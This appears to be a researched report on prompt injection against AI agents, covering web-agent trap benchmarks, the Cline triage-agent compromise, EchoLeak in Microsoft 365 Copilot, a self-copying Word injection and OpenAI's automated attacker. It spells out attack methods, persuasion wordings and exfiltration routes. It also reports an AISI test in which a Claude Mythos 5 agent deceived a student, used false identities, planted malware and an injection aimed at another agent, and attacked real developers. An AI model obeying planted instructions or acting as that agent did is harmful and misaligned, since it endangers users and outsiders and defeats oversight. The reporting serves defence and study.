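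Franklin and colleagues kept the qualification and added that the rate of full success was substantially lower. A summary of their paper on DAIR.AI Academy still includes the word "partially", but it presents the figure as the DeepMind researchers' own finding.

*ANGLER* (October 2026), a more recent benchmark, found the same gap between how often agents engage with planted content and how often the attacker's goal has been met by the end of the run. Agents engaged with planted pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attack succeeded in only 17.1%. For content meant to distract the agent, the figures were 47.0% and 17.8%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, engaged with pop-ups in 83.3% of cases, and the attack succeeded in 42.3%.

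An agent's incompetence is a poor long-term defence. Paul's attack required Claude to spell out a name, a city and an employer by following the correct series of links, and Claude managed it. Each click revealed one letter, so an attacker using this method starts getting information from the agent's first click.

A capable agent may also finish the user's task, which makes the attack less noticeable. *WebTrap* (2026) tests traps disguised as an extra step in the task and counts how often the agent achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's in the same run. Agents did so substantially more often with these traps than with the other attacks in the comparison. Agents that accepted the extra step tended to complete it and then return to the user's task.

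*AI Agent Traps* gives a figure of over 80% for two unrelated attacks. One, from *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), targets agents that look up past cases before they act. Such an agent stores earlier requests with their solutions. When a new request arrives, the agent's software converts it into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds the stored requests with the most similar vectors, and adds them to the context as examples to follow.

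Chen and colleagues planted a few false cases in the store. They then searched for a short trigger phrase that would move the vectors of requests containing it away from those of ordinary requests and close to one another. Since the false cases also contained the trigger, the agent would retrieve them whenever a user's request included the phrase. An agent driving a car might then retrieve examples of sudden stops and imitate them. Requests without the trigger worked almost exactly as before.

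The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of more than 80% across three agents, which drove cars, answered questions and handled health records. According to its introduction, the agents retrieved the false cases 82% of the time, but the whole attack succeeded 63% of the time, so the abstract's figure seems to describe retrieval alone. The attacker also needs write access to the agent's store and a user whose request contains the trigger phrase, which a web page can't arrange by itself.

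The other figure comes from *Mind the Web* (2025), in which Shapira and colleagues tested five web agents with commands disguised as helpful guidance for the user's task. Franklin and colleagues cite it for success rates above 80% in stealing files, passwords and other secrets. In one demonstration on the researchers' own travel site, the agent Browser Use opened the computer's "hosts" file and sent the contents to the attacker's server. That file is a list of network addresses and usually contains nothing private, but the same method could steal private files. In another demonstration, the agent Do Browser posted an unauthorised message on Twitter.

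In every case, researchers built the trap and made sure an agent encountered it, so none of these numbers measures how often agents on the open web fall into traps.

### Which forms of persuasion worked

Paul had to persuade Claude that spelling out a name was reasonable. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, by Korgul, Yang and colleagues, mostly at the University of Oxford, compares ways of persuading an agent. For each of six copied websites, the researchers wrote three ordinary tasks, such as finding a deadline in an email or checking a job candidate's profile. They planted text in each site urging the agent to click a button or a link.

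Each text paired one of seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on human persuasion with one of five techniques known to manipulate language models. This gave 35 texts for each of the 18 tasks, or 630 runs per model. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Korgul and colleagues chose this measure because it is unambiguous and because the attacker controls everything the agent reads from then on. The measure doesn't show whether the agent would have gone on to do damage.

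| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate (share of runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

Overall, 948 of 3,780 attacks (25%) succeeded. Llama's low rate is probably due in part to its limited ability, since it also failed most of the ordinary tasks. In another 639 runs, the agent encountered the planted text and then reached the 35-step limit. It did not go to the attacker's site in those runs, but the attack may still have kept it from finishing its task. All six models date from 2025 and newer ones have since replaced them, so the comparisons between kinds of text are now more useful than the success rates.

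Korgul and colleagues report each principle's share of the successful attacks. Each principle appeared in 540 runs, so these shares can be converted into success rates. Social proof, the claim that others have already completed a step, worked in 32% of its runs. Consistency, the claim that the agent itself has always clicked a link before, worked in 31%. Appeals to authority worked in 24%, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%.

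The techniques aimed at language models varied more in how often they worked. Strings of odd-looking characters, made-up examples of earlier clicks, and numbered steps written as if they were the agent's own reasoning each worked in about 30% of runs. Orders to ignore previous instructions, which the Common Crawl searches were best suited to finding, worked in only 15%.

The models' written reasoning shows why a fake login is a good pretext. Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked to collect negative restaurant reviews, found a notice requiring visitors to accept terms and conditions first. It concluded that the notice was blocking the reviews and clicked. DeepSeek-R1 decided that a planted button in an email would reveal the rest of the message. In both cases the trap stood between the agent and something the user had asked for. When the planted text instead offered Claude a helpful shortcut in a friendly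 tone, Claude reported it to the user as suspicious.

In a controlled comparison on the copy of Gmail, with the same task and 35 matched pairs of texts, three models clicked buttons far more often than links. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-OSS-120B each clicked 46% of the buttons and 6% of the links, while Gemini 2.5 Flash clicked 66% and 9%. Paul's site relied on links, but Claude fetched the site's pages by address and had no buttons to press, so we can infer little from these rates about his chances of success.

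Korgul and colleagues also changed up to a fifth of the wording to mention the user's task, for instance by replacing "content" with "event details". Across the six models, successful attacks rose from 7 to 39 out of 210 on a calendar task, and from 14 to 35 on a food-delivery task. The paper describes these as the two most vulnerable tasks, which seems inconsistent with their starting rates of 3% and 7%, when the average was 25%. The sample is small, as the researchers acknowledge, but the increase makes sense, because an attacker who runs a restaurant's page can guess that visiting agents want the menu, the prices or a table.

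The attacker doesn't need to know which model will visit. Texts that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other five models 82.5% of the time on average, while texts that worked on DeepSeek-R1 did so only 39.1% of the time. An attacker can therefore develop a text against the most resistant model available and expect it to work on most of the weaker ones.

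## Instructions planted for coding agents in software repositories

An attacker on GitHub, where millions of developers store and discuss their code, can sometimes look up which model will read a planted instruction, whereas a restaurant owner who hides text for visiting agents has to guess. Cline, an open-source coding tool, kept the settings of one of its AI helpers in a public file beside its code. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reproduces the settings, which name the model, list the tools it may use and include the instructions it receives. Anyone could copy the setup and practise attacks on the copy, as Khan, a security researcher, did.

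### Why attackers want to reach coding agents

A coding agent reads, writes and runs software for a developer, and strangers wrote much of what it reads. Anyone with a GitHub account can file bug reports (issues) and propose code changes (pull requests) on most public projects, or repositories. Most software is also built on packages by people the developer has never met, and an agent may consult each package's documentation. The fake Python library in Zscaler's report relied on agents reading its documentation.

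The agent also has more power than one that only browses, because it can run commands, often on a machine that holds passwords, access keys and unpublished code. An attacker who controls the agent may also be able to reach the users of the developer's software by tampering with its next release (a supply-chain attack).

Attackers can also time and disguise these instructions more easily than ones on web pages. An attacker who plants instructions on a web page has to wait for an agent to visit, but some projects start an agent automatically whenever a new issue arrives, so the attacker decides when it runs. The commands an attacker wants are also ones that coding agents run all day. A request to install a package looks routine in a bug report, while there is no obvious reason for a hotel page to include a request for a booking confirmation from someone's mailbox.

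Other projects besides Cline were exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for finding flaws of this kind in their agents and then kept quiet about them. Without an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, security scanners can't warn a team that it is still running an old, exposed version.

### From an issue title to Cline's publishing keys

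On 21 December 2025 Cline's developers set up an agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, to sort GitHub issues and write first replies. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it could run commands without approval. The software inserted each issue's title directly into the agent's instructions.

Khan's test title looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. The package came from a copy of Cline's code that Khan controlled. Packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect the code before it ran. Claude complied in every attempt in Khan's copy of the repository. Closed models had rarely obeyed the injections that Khodayari and colleagues took from the open web, but most of those were absurd requests, while Khan's was a plausible step in the job.

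The triage agent had little direct power over the project. It could read the code and answer issues, and the only secret it could reach directly was Cline's key for using Claude. But an attacker could reach the publishing keys through a cache, where GitHub stores files so that a project's automated jobs don't have to download the same components every time. The triage job shared this cache with the job that published an experimental version of Cline each night, and the nightly job had the publishing keys.

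Nobody can overwrite a cache entry, but once the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, and then store tampered files under the same names. The nightly job would load these and run the attacker's code, which would expose the job's keys. The attacker could also use the keys for the experimental version to publish the official one.

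Khan reported this to Cline on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but the developers did not answer. On 9 February he published his findings, and Cline removed the triage agent within about 30 minutes.

### Someone else had already found it

By then another person had probably stolen the keys. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, reconstructed the attack with the help of an AI agent. He recovered a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. An unknown account, with a name that imitated GitHub's own automation, had opened it on 28 January. The issue's title followed the wording of tests that Khan had run in a public copy of the repository. The attacker closed the issue after about five minutes and renamed it "user error".

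A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository of the software company New Relic with an older trick, putting a command in the name of a branch (a parallel version of the code). Bargury takes this as a sign that the attacker was after the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws. The attacker seems to have treated prompt injection as one more way into an automated job, for use when the others didn't apply.

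Bargury states with high confidence that this account stole Cline's keys and published the later release. The evidence for the planted issue and for the use of a stolen key is good, but the evidence connecting them is thinner. Bargury couldn't recover the script that the planted package would have run. Khan had noticed failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that showed signs of his own publicly available cache-tampering tool, but he calls the triage agent only the most obvious way in. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed. Still, the planted issue, the failures a few days later and the eventual use of a stolen key make another route seem unlikely.

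Cline then had a second chance to prevent the release. On 10 February an anonymous writer told Khan that Cline's keys for two publishing services, npm and OpenVSX, still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced every key, but it had deleted the wrong npm key. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) explains that the developers had checked a management page that showed no active keys, but the page didn't list the one that still worked. Cline maintains that it had replaced the OpenVSX key properly on 9 February.

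### What the unauthorised release did

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, on the same computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later.

Nobody has published a count of affected machines. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads, but that figure may include automated builds and repeat downloads by the same machine. Microsoft's security researchers noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so the release reached some real computers. Cline's extension for code editors, which had passed five million installs,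 was unaffected.

Rizwan reports that no malicious code reached users and nobody took their data. A researcher at Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), also considers the impact low, partly because the release installed OpenClaw without starting its background service. Bargury objects to Cline's low severity rating because an attacker with that key could have published anything. The actual harm was small because the person holding the key chose to add something harmless, and Cline's defences played no part in that choice.

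Only the first step needed a language model, and even that was partly an ordinary mistake. Rizwan compares giving an agent a command line while it reads strangers' text to giving every GitHub user a command line. A triage agent that could only read files and post replies would have been just as easy to fool, but could have done far less damage. The later failures were a shared cache in a job that held secrets, experimental releases with the same publishing rights as official ones, five weeks of unanswered warnings and a failed key replacement. Security teams knew about all of these problems long before coding agents existed. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm keys, and each release now carries a cryptographic record of the code and the job that produced it.

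### Skills that carry the attacker's instructions

OpenClaw users face a more direct version of the same risk. They can extend the agent with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task. Anyone can offer skills on OpenClaw's public marketplace, and attackers have used it to distribute malicious ones. An issue title does damage only if the agent treats it as a command rather than data, but users install skills so that the agent will follow them. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would therefore follow a malicious skill.

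A skill can be flawed without being malicious. Even a well-meaning author puts users at risk by writing a skill that copies a password into a log file, or that fetches some of its instructions from a web page somebody else could change. Audits that count flawed and malicious skills together give a fair idea of how much care a user needs, but they overstate how many people are attacking agents. A flawed skill that fetches instructions can also become part of an attack later, if somebody takes over the page.

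### An AI agent that planted an injection

In July 2026 an AI agent wrote a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well these models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which is available only to approved organisations, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

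That agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small test network. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* that the agent noticed a machine in the network contacting GitHub after its permitted attempts failed. It looked for the project that machine might be downloading software from and wrongly settled on myNetwork, a network scanner whose developer had nothing to do with the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the developer's email domain matched a name in the test network's records, which reinforced the agent's mistake.

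The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a pull request that looked like a repair but contained hidden malware. It also filed an issue with another of the developer's projects. The issue looked like a bug report but contained a hidden injection aimed at the developer's coding agent, Claude Code. The technical report says the agent "planned" this injection (quoted in Willison, 2026), but a member of the public found it in the issue, so the agent did post it.

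He was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who contributed to GitHub projects to improve his chances of an internship. He warned the developer that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied it and changed the code, claiming the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account, under the name of a German engineer, to vouch for the first. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent timed that comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The agent also emailed two developers under false names, and some of the messages carried malicious downloads.

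Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person (NDTV, *AI Agent Lied To A Student*). He tested the code in an isolated environment, asked Claude for a second opinion and stood by his warning. The developer rejected the pull request. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, although, according to the technical report, the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment of a suspicious user who had run its code.

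### The conditions of the test

The agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous activity. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction. In some runs it had also mistakenly supplied the instructions for an easier test, which led the agent to believe that the intended solution was off limits. But agents also misbehaved in other runs with correct instructions, so the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehaviour.

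After reading the published prompt, the security writer Schneier concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. He may well be right about the prompt's wording, but that does not settle whether the agent would have stopped if it had understood that its targets were real people. Its reasoning about whether they were real was inconsistent. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews, 2026) quotes a passage in which the agent judged that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet it still treated the developers as part of the exercise.

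In October, AISI and Anthropic replayed the incident. AISI gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to that point, edited to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. When AISI asked, the model often agreed that going ahead would cause harm, and then went ahead. This makes simple confusion a poor explanation and suggests a clearer description of the target would not have prevented the attack. AISI now thinks an explicit ban on deceiving outsiders might help, but the replays didn't test one.

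*Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the original transcript, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. The comparison somewhat favours the other models, because they were continuing work that Mythos 5 had begun and may have been less inclined to follow its plan. The gap is still large enough to suggest that training makes a considerable difference.

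### What an agent brings to the attack

Whoever attacked Cline copied a stranger's text, which takes almost no effort but works only on targets that share the same weakness. The Mythos 5 agent did work that attackers would normally have to do by hand for each victim. It researched the maintainers, wrote a plausible fix for their particular program, and answered objections in public. Piergiorgio Ladisa, a specialist in supply-chain security, told Reuters that agents could greatly increase the scale of such attempts.

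AISI does not report what the attack cost, and its agent ran on a public institute's budget. The mistaken choice of target is probably a better guide to what cheap attacks will look like. A human attacker who had spent days on false identities would have good reason to check first that the project was the right one. If each attempt costs little, an attacker can tolerate being wrong most of the time, and unrelated developers will have to deal with the failures.

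In the 34.5 hours covered by AISI's timeline of the main attack, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. In its other actions, Mythos 5 appealed against the suspension of a GitHub account. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also persistent. It registered with six internet services and got past four tests meant to keep out bots before its attack failed because of a technical mismatch. But persistence also leaves more traces, and the alarm at AISI was set off by the main agent's traffic over Tor, a network that disguises the origin of traffic, which it used to get around GitHub's restrictions. By the time AISI had stopped the runs, Demir and the developer had dealt with the pull request. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance kept the attempts from succeeding.

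The agents also wrote text for other machines. The hidden injection gave commands. Another message, written for the next AI reader and disguised as the output of an automated tool, said that the pull request was approved and waiting to be merged, which was closer to a honeytrap. In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published its GitHub login details with instructions for other agents taking the same test, and later agents found and used them. This shows that agents can reach one another through public text, but these readers shared the writer's goal and needed no persuading.

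A model might have an advantage when attacking a related model. Ye and colleagues found that forged reasoning worked far better in the target's own style, and a Claude model writing for Claude Code could produce something close to that style without studying it. The planted issue gives little support for this idea, because it was an ordinary fake bug report of a kind a person had already used against Cline. The agent also had no way to see how the target responded. Automated attackers built for testing can see this, and a hostile agent could do so by rehearsing on a copy of a public project's setup, as Khan did. Even then, success would depend on how the target was running. Claude Code on a developer's own machine has an approval system for risky commands, whereas Cline's triage agent had advance permission and ran unsupervised.

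## Microsoft Copilot: a silent data leak and a document that copies its own instructions

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs, including Outlook, Word and Teams, answers questions by searching the emails and files its user can open. Anyone who knows the user's email address can therefore send text that Copilot may read. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak information from those emails and files. The flaw became known as EchoLeak and is listed in the public register of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

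### How an unopened email could leak a company's files

When an employee asks Copilot a question, the software first searches for emails and documents that seem relevant and adds them to the context. The search includes emails from strangers, so the employee doesn't have to open one for Copilot to read it. The attacker doesn't choose which question retrieves the email or when, but the email can sit in the mailbox until a routine request does, such as a summary of recent messages or a question about a project.

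Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the rest of the attack from Aim's disclosure. Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injections in incoming text. Aim worded its email as a business request to the human recipient, and the classifier let it through. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention the email in its answer, so the employee would have had no hint of where the attack came from.

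Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so the attack used a link to get the data out. The planted text instructed Copilot to take the most sensitive details in its context, add them to a web address belonging to the attacker, and put that address in its answer as a link. Markdown, the simple formatting notation that the model uses, has two usual ways of writing a link. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers but recognised only one of these ways, and Aim used the other.

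The employee would still have had to click, so Aim had Copilot present the address as the location of an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved domains, which should have blocked the request. But one approved address belonged to a Teams service that fetches previews of other web pages. Aim sent the request through that service, which passed it on to the attacker's server with the stolen details inside.

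Security researchers call such an attack zero-click, although the employee does have to ask Copilot an ordinary question. The last step resembles Ayush Paul's attack on Claude, since both vendors had restricted the addresses that could receive data and both attackers found a permitted one they could use.

Aim reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which began work on it in the spring. Microsoft made the change on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It published the vulnerability on 11 June, the day Aim described the attack. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US government's vulnerability database rated it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers.

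Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it was best placed to look for earlier victims, who would probably have noticed nothing beyond a broken image. The lack of known exploitation is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't rule out that a careful attacker used EchoLeak. A similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, called ShadowLeak, would have been even harder for a customer to detect, because the request carrying the data left from the provider's servers and might never have appeared in the customer's network records.

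After Microsoft blocked the route EchoLeak used to send data out, Copilot still had others. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes a later set of flaws, one of which used a web page preview to carry data out. Microsoft has patched those too.

### A Word document that passes on its instructions

In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy (2026) used Copilot for Word to show that planted text could spread through a company even after the attacker's own file was gone.

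He wrote instructions in white eight-point letters in a document that looked like a market analysis. Word removes colour and font size before it passes a document's text to the model, so the model received the instructions as ordinary text, as with the white letters on the hotel page. He instructed Copilot to change the report it was writing. He also instructed it to copy the whole hidden text into the new report and conceal it there, claiming that this helped readability and source tracking. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Copilot halved every financial figure and added the hidden text in white letters, without telling the user about either change.

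Måløy then removed the market analysis, attached only the altered first-quarter report, and asked Copilot to draft one for the second quarter. Copilot halved the figures again and copied the instructions into the new report. The instructions now came from an internal report, which an employee would have less reason to distrust than a download. Anyone tracing the false figures later would find no outside document among the second report's sources.

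Several things have to happen for the text to spread:

- Somebody must use Copilot to draft or edit a document. Opening or forwarding a carrier does nothing by itself.
- The carrier must enter the context, either because the user attaches it or because Copilot finds it in the user's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage, and judges it relevant.
- The model must obey the instruction to copy as well as read it.
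- Somebody must then use the new document as a source for another one.

The second condition is easier to meet than it sounds. In one of Måløy's tests, Copilot searched for a quarterly report and retrieved the malicious analysis from outside the folder that held the other sources. Microsoft says a draft can draw on up to 20 files, emails or meetings, and few people will check that many for white text.

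### What Microsoft changed in 144 days

Måløy reported the problem to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and allowed 90 days before publication. He extended the deadline twice and published on 28 July, after 144 days.

Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 31 March. On 3 April it introduced a new editing mode for Copilot, which blocked the attack's original wording. Måløy confirmed this on 9 April, but the same day he got past the new mode with a different task, manipulating financial figures. In June Microsoft asked him to wait until 15 July. The day before that deadline, it moved Copilot for Word to OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5. On 15 July Måløy repeated the whole attack on the even newer GPT-5.6. Telepolis.pl's *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* reports that he then gave Microsoft another two weeks.

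The test on GPT-5.6 doesn't by itself show that GPT-5.5 had failed, because they are different models. But Måløy writes that he had reproduced the attack with all of Microsoft's current mitigations in place, and that the general weakness was still open when he published. He described the method because, he argued, companies couldn't protect themselves from a risk they hadn't heard of, but he withheld his exact wording. He advised companies to distrust outside documents, check attachments before starting Copilot, and check its output before sharing it, though he says none of these steps fully solves the problem.

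Microsoft also uses classifiers that look for injected instructions, though it says they may not be available everywhere in Copilot. Måløy doubts that such filters can solve the problem. A model has to read a text to judge it, so, in his words, "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection". This is a good argument against relying on a language model as the only defence. It applies less to ordinary software that removes white-on-white text before the model receives it, although an attacker could then put the instructions in visible small print deep in a long document.

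### When the copies multiply

A text that can copy itself won't necessarily spread far. Let *n* be the average number of later Copilot drafts that use a carrier as a source, and *p* the chance that Copilot copies the instructions into any one of them. Each carrier then produces on average

*R* = *n* × *p*

new carriers. Starting from one document, the expected number of new carriers after *k* rounds of copying is *R<sup>k</sup>*. The number grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks towards zero if it is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same threshold for infectious diseases.

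Suppose, using invented numbers, that employees use each carrier in four later drafts and Copilot copies the instructions 30% of the time. Each carrier would then produce an average of *R* = 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 new ones. The tenth round would add about six carriers on average, bringing the expected total to about 32, counting the first. If Microsoft reduced the chance of copying to 15%, *R* would fall to 0.6. Injections could still succeed, but the spread would die out after an expected total of 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 documents.

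Even with *R* at 1.2, about 60% of chains that begin with one document would eventually die out, assuming every carrier gets exactly four uses and each use is independent. The first document has a 24% chance (0.7<sup>4</sup>) of producing no copies at all, and the other failed chains end later. An attacker could improve the odds by planting several documents.

The pace depends on how often people reuse documents. If each report feeds only into the next quarter's report, ten rounds take two and a half years. Templates and widely used summaries would spread the text much faster, because many people draw on the same file within days. The formula overstates growth once carriers are common, because a draft that uses two of them becomes only one new carrier.

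Måløy's demonstration shows that *p* is above zero and that copying can work twice in a row. Estimating *p* would take many repeated drafts, and estimating *n* would take records of how a company reuses its documents. The payload affects both *p* and *n*. If it halves the revenue figure in a report, someone in finance will notice, and people stop reusing a report they know is wrong. An attacker who wanted the text to spread would make smaller changes, or none until later.

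An earlier worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), described in 2024 research, worked through email. A planted message made an AI email assistant include the message in its replies, so the recipients' assistants could pick it up too. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes its spread as "sublinear", far slower than the growth in the example above. Måløy acknowledges this worm and claims only that his is among the first to travel in documents through the normal use of a mainstream office suite.

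### How far each attack got

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) argue that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a name for attacks like these, because it describes how hostile text gets in, while the damage depends on what happens afterwards. They call such text "promptware", or malware that works through prompts, and divide an attack into seven stages. Security specialists already use similar lists, called kill chains, for conventional intrusions, because a defender can stop an attack by blocking any stage it depends on.

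The table gives the paper's rating of EchoLeak. The Word attack came six months after the paper, so the rating in its column comes from applying the paper's definitions to Måløy's account.

| Stage | What happens | EchoLeak | Word document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the context | Yes | Yes |
| Privilege escalation | The text overcomes limits on what the model is willing to do | Yes | Arguable |
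| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model find out what data and tools it can reach | No | No |
| Persistence | The text survives beyond one session | Yes, in the mailbox | Yes, in saved files |
| Command and control | The model keeps fetching new orders from the attacker | No | No |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other users, programs or devices | No | Yes, through reused documents |
| Actions on objective | The attacker's goal is met | Data leaves | Figures change |

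Privilege escalation is the least convincing stage in both cases. Brodt and colleagues equate it with jailbreaking, but for EchoLeak they list Copilot's automatic mixing of retrieved emails with internal data as this stage, which is how the product normally worked. A model also does not need to abandon its safety training to edit figures or copy a paragraph. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that initial access may be enough when the planted text asks for something the model would ordinarily do.

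Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and found that attacks had grown longer. None of the three from 2023 reached four stages, while 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026 did. No attack had more than five. (The paper's total for attacks with four or more stages is 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in the detailed table.) Most entries are researchers' demonstrations, and researchers have good reason to publish longer and more striking chains, so the trend is better evidence of what is possible than of what criminals do.

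The collection's 36 entries include data leaks that researchers demonstrated before EchoLeak, in Bing Chat in 2023 and in Copilot itself in August 2024. These contradict Reddy and Gujral's claim that EchoLeak was the first known case in which somebody weaponised prompt injection to take data from a deployed AI system. EchoLeak seems to be new because it got the data out without a click, and it had no more confirmed victims than the earlier leaks.

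The scheme suggests defending against the Word attack at the copying stage. Brodt and colleagues describe software that compares a model's input with its output and flags passages that appear to replicate themselves. They rate it as easy to install but say it takes a lot of work to maintain, because attackers can vary the wording. The software doesn't have to catch every copy, since blocking half of them was enough in the invented example.

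### One company could change the product for everyone

Researchers found both flaws and told Microsoft before publishing, and neither disclosure reported an attack on a customer. Criminals may not have taken up these attacks, probably because simpler crimes are still profitable. Disclosure also favours the defender more here than in the Cline case, where a stranger found Khan's tests in a public repository and used them while Khan's warnings went unanswered. Måløy tested a commercial service in private, and the vendor replied within three days.

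Microsoft could also fix Copilot for all its customers at once. It fixed EchoLeak on its own servers a month before the attack became public, so no customer stayed exposed by forgetting to install an update. But central control also means that a flaw in Copilot exposes every company that uses it, and by mid-2024 there were more than 10,000 such companies, according to Reddy and Gujral.

Some of Microsoft's fixes don't protect every customer. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes two flaws Måløy found earlier. One let a web page plant a false memory in Copilot, and Microsoft fixed it for every customer. The other let emails make Copilot in Outlook misstate meeting times or insert internal material into replies to the attacker. Microsoft's fix for this flaw works only if the customer has switched on a setting that marks outside senders.

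The Word attack is harder to fix than EchoLeak. Engineers could stop EchoLeak by closing the particular route it used to get data out of the product. Måløy's document relied on Copilot for Word's basic function, which is to read sources and write a new document from them. Microsoft could deliver a new model to all its customers in a day, but it had no version that reliably avoided copying the hidden text.

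## Attackers that learn from each failure

Håkon Måløy got past Microsoft's new editing mode for Copilot on the same day he confirmed that it blocked his original wording. An attack is called adaptive when the attacker revises it in response to a defence. Many published tests of defences use a fixed list of attacks, often written before the defence existed. In late 2025 a group of researchers broke twelve published defences by revising attacks until they worked, and OpenAI described a model it had trained to attack its own browser agent in the same way.

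### How OpenAI attacks its own browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to mail and other accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a second model that looks for injections that work on this agent. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The method works like this:

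1. The attacking model drafts an injection, such as an email, and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent as if it had come across that text, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model revises the text and tries again, several times, before submitting a final version.
4. Training rewards the attacking model for final versions that work.
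5. OpenAI trains the next version of the browser agent to ignore the attacks that succeeded.

The attacking model learns from the record within a single attempt and through training across attempts. The record is much more useful than knowing only whether the attack succeeded. If the agent opened the email but became suspicious of one sentence, the attacking model can rewrite that sentence and keep the rest.

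Scoring attacks had been an obstacle to this kind of training. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an earlier paper on automated attacks, explains that no single grader covers all the goals an attacker might have for an injection. OpenAI says most previous systems found only simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or one unwanted tool call. Its new attacking model could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and used strategies that OpenAI's human testers and outside researchers had not reported.

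In OpenAI's published example, a malicious email in the user's inbox contains instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent opens the email, treats the planted instructions as authoritative and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

The attack needs only an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send its own. OpenAI says its agents should ask for confirmation before sending an email. The user could then stop the letter, but only if they read the request properly.

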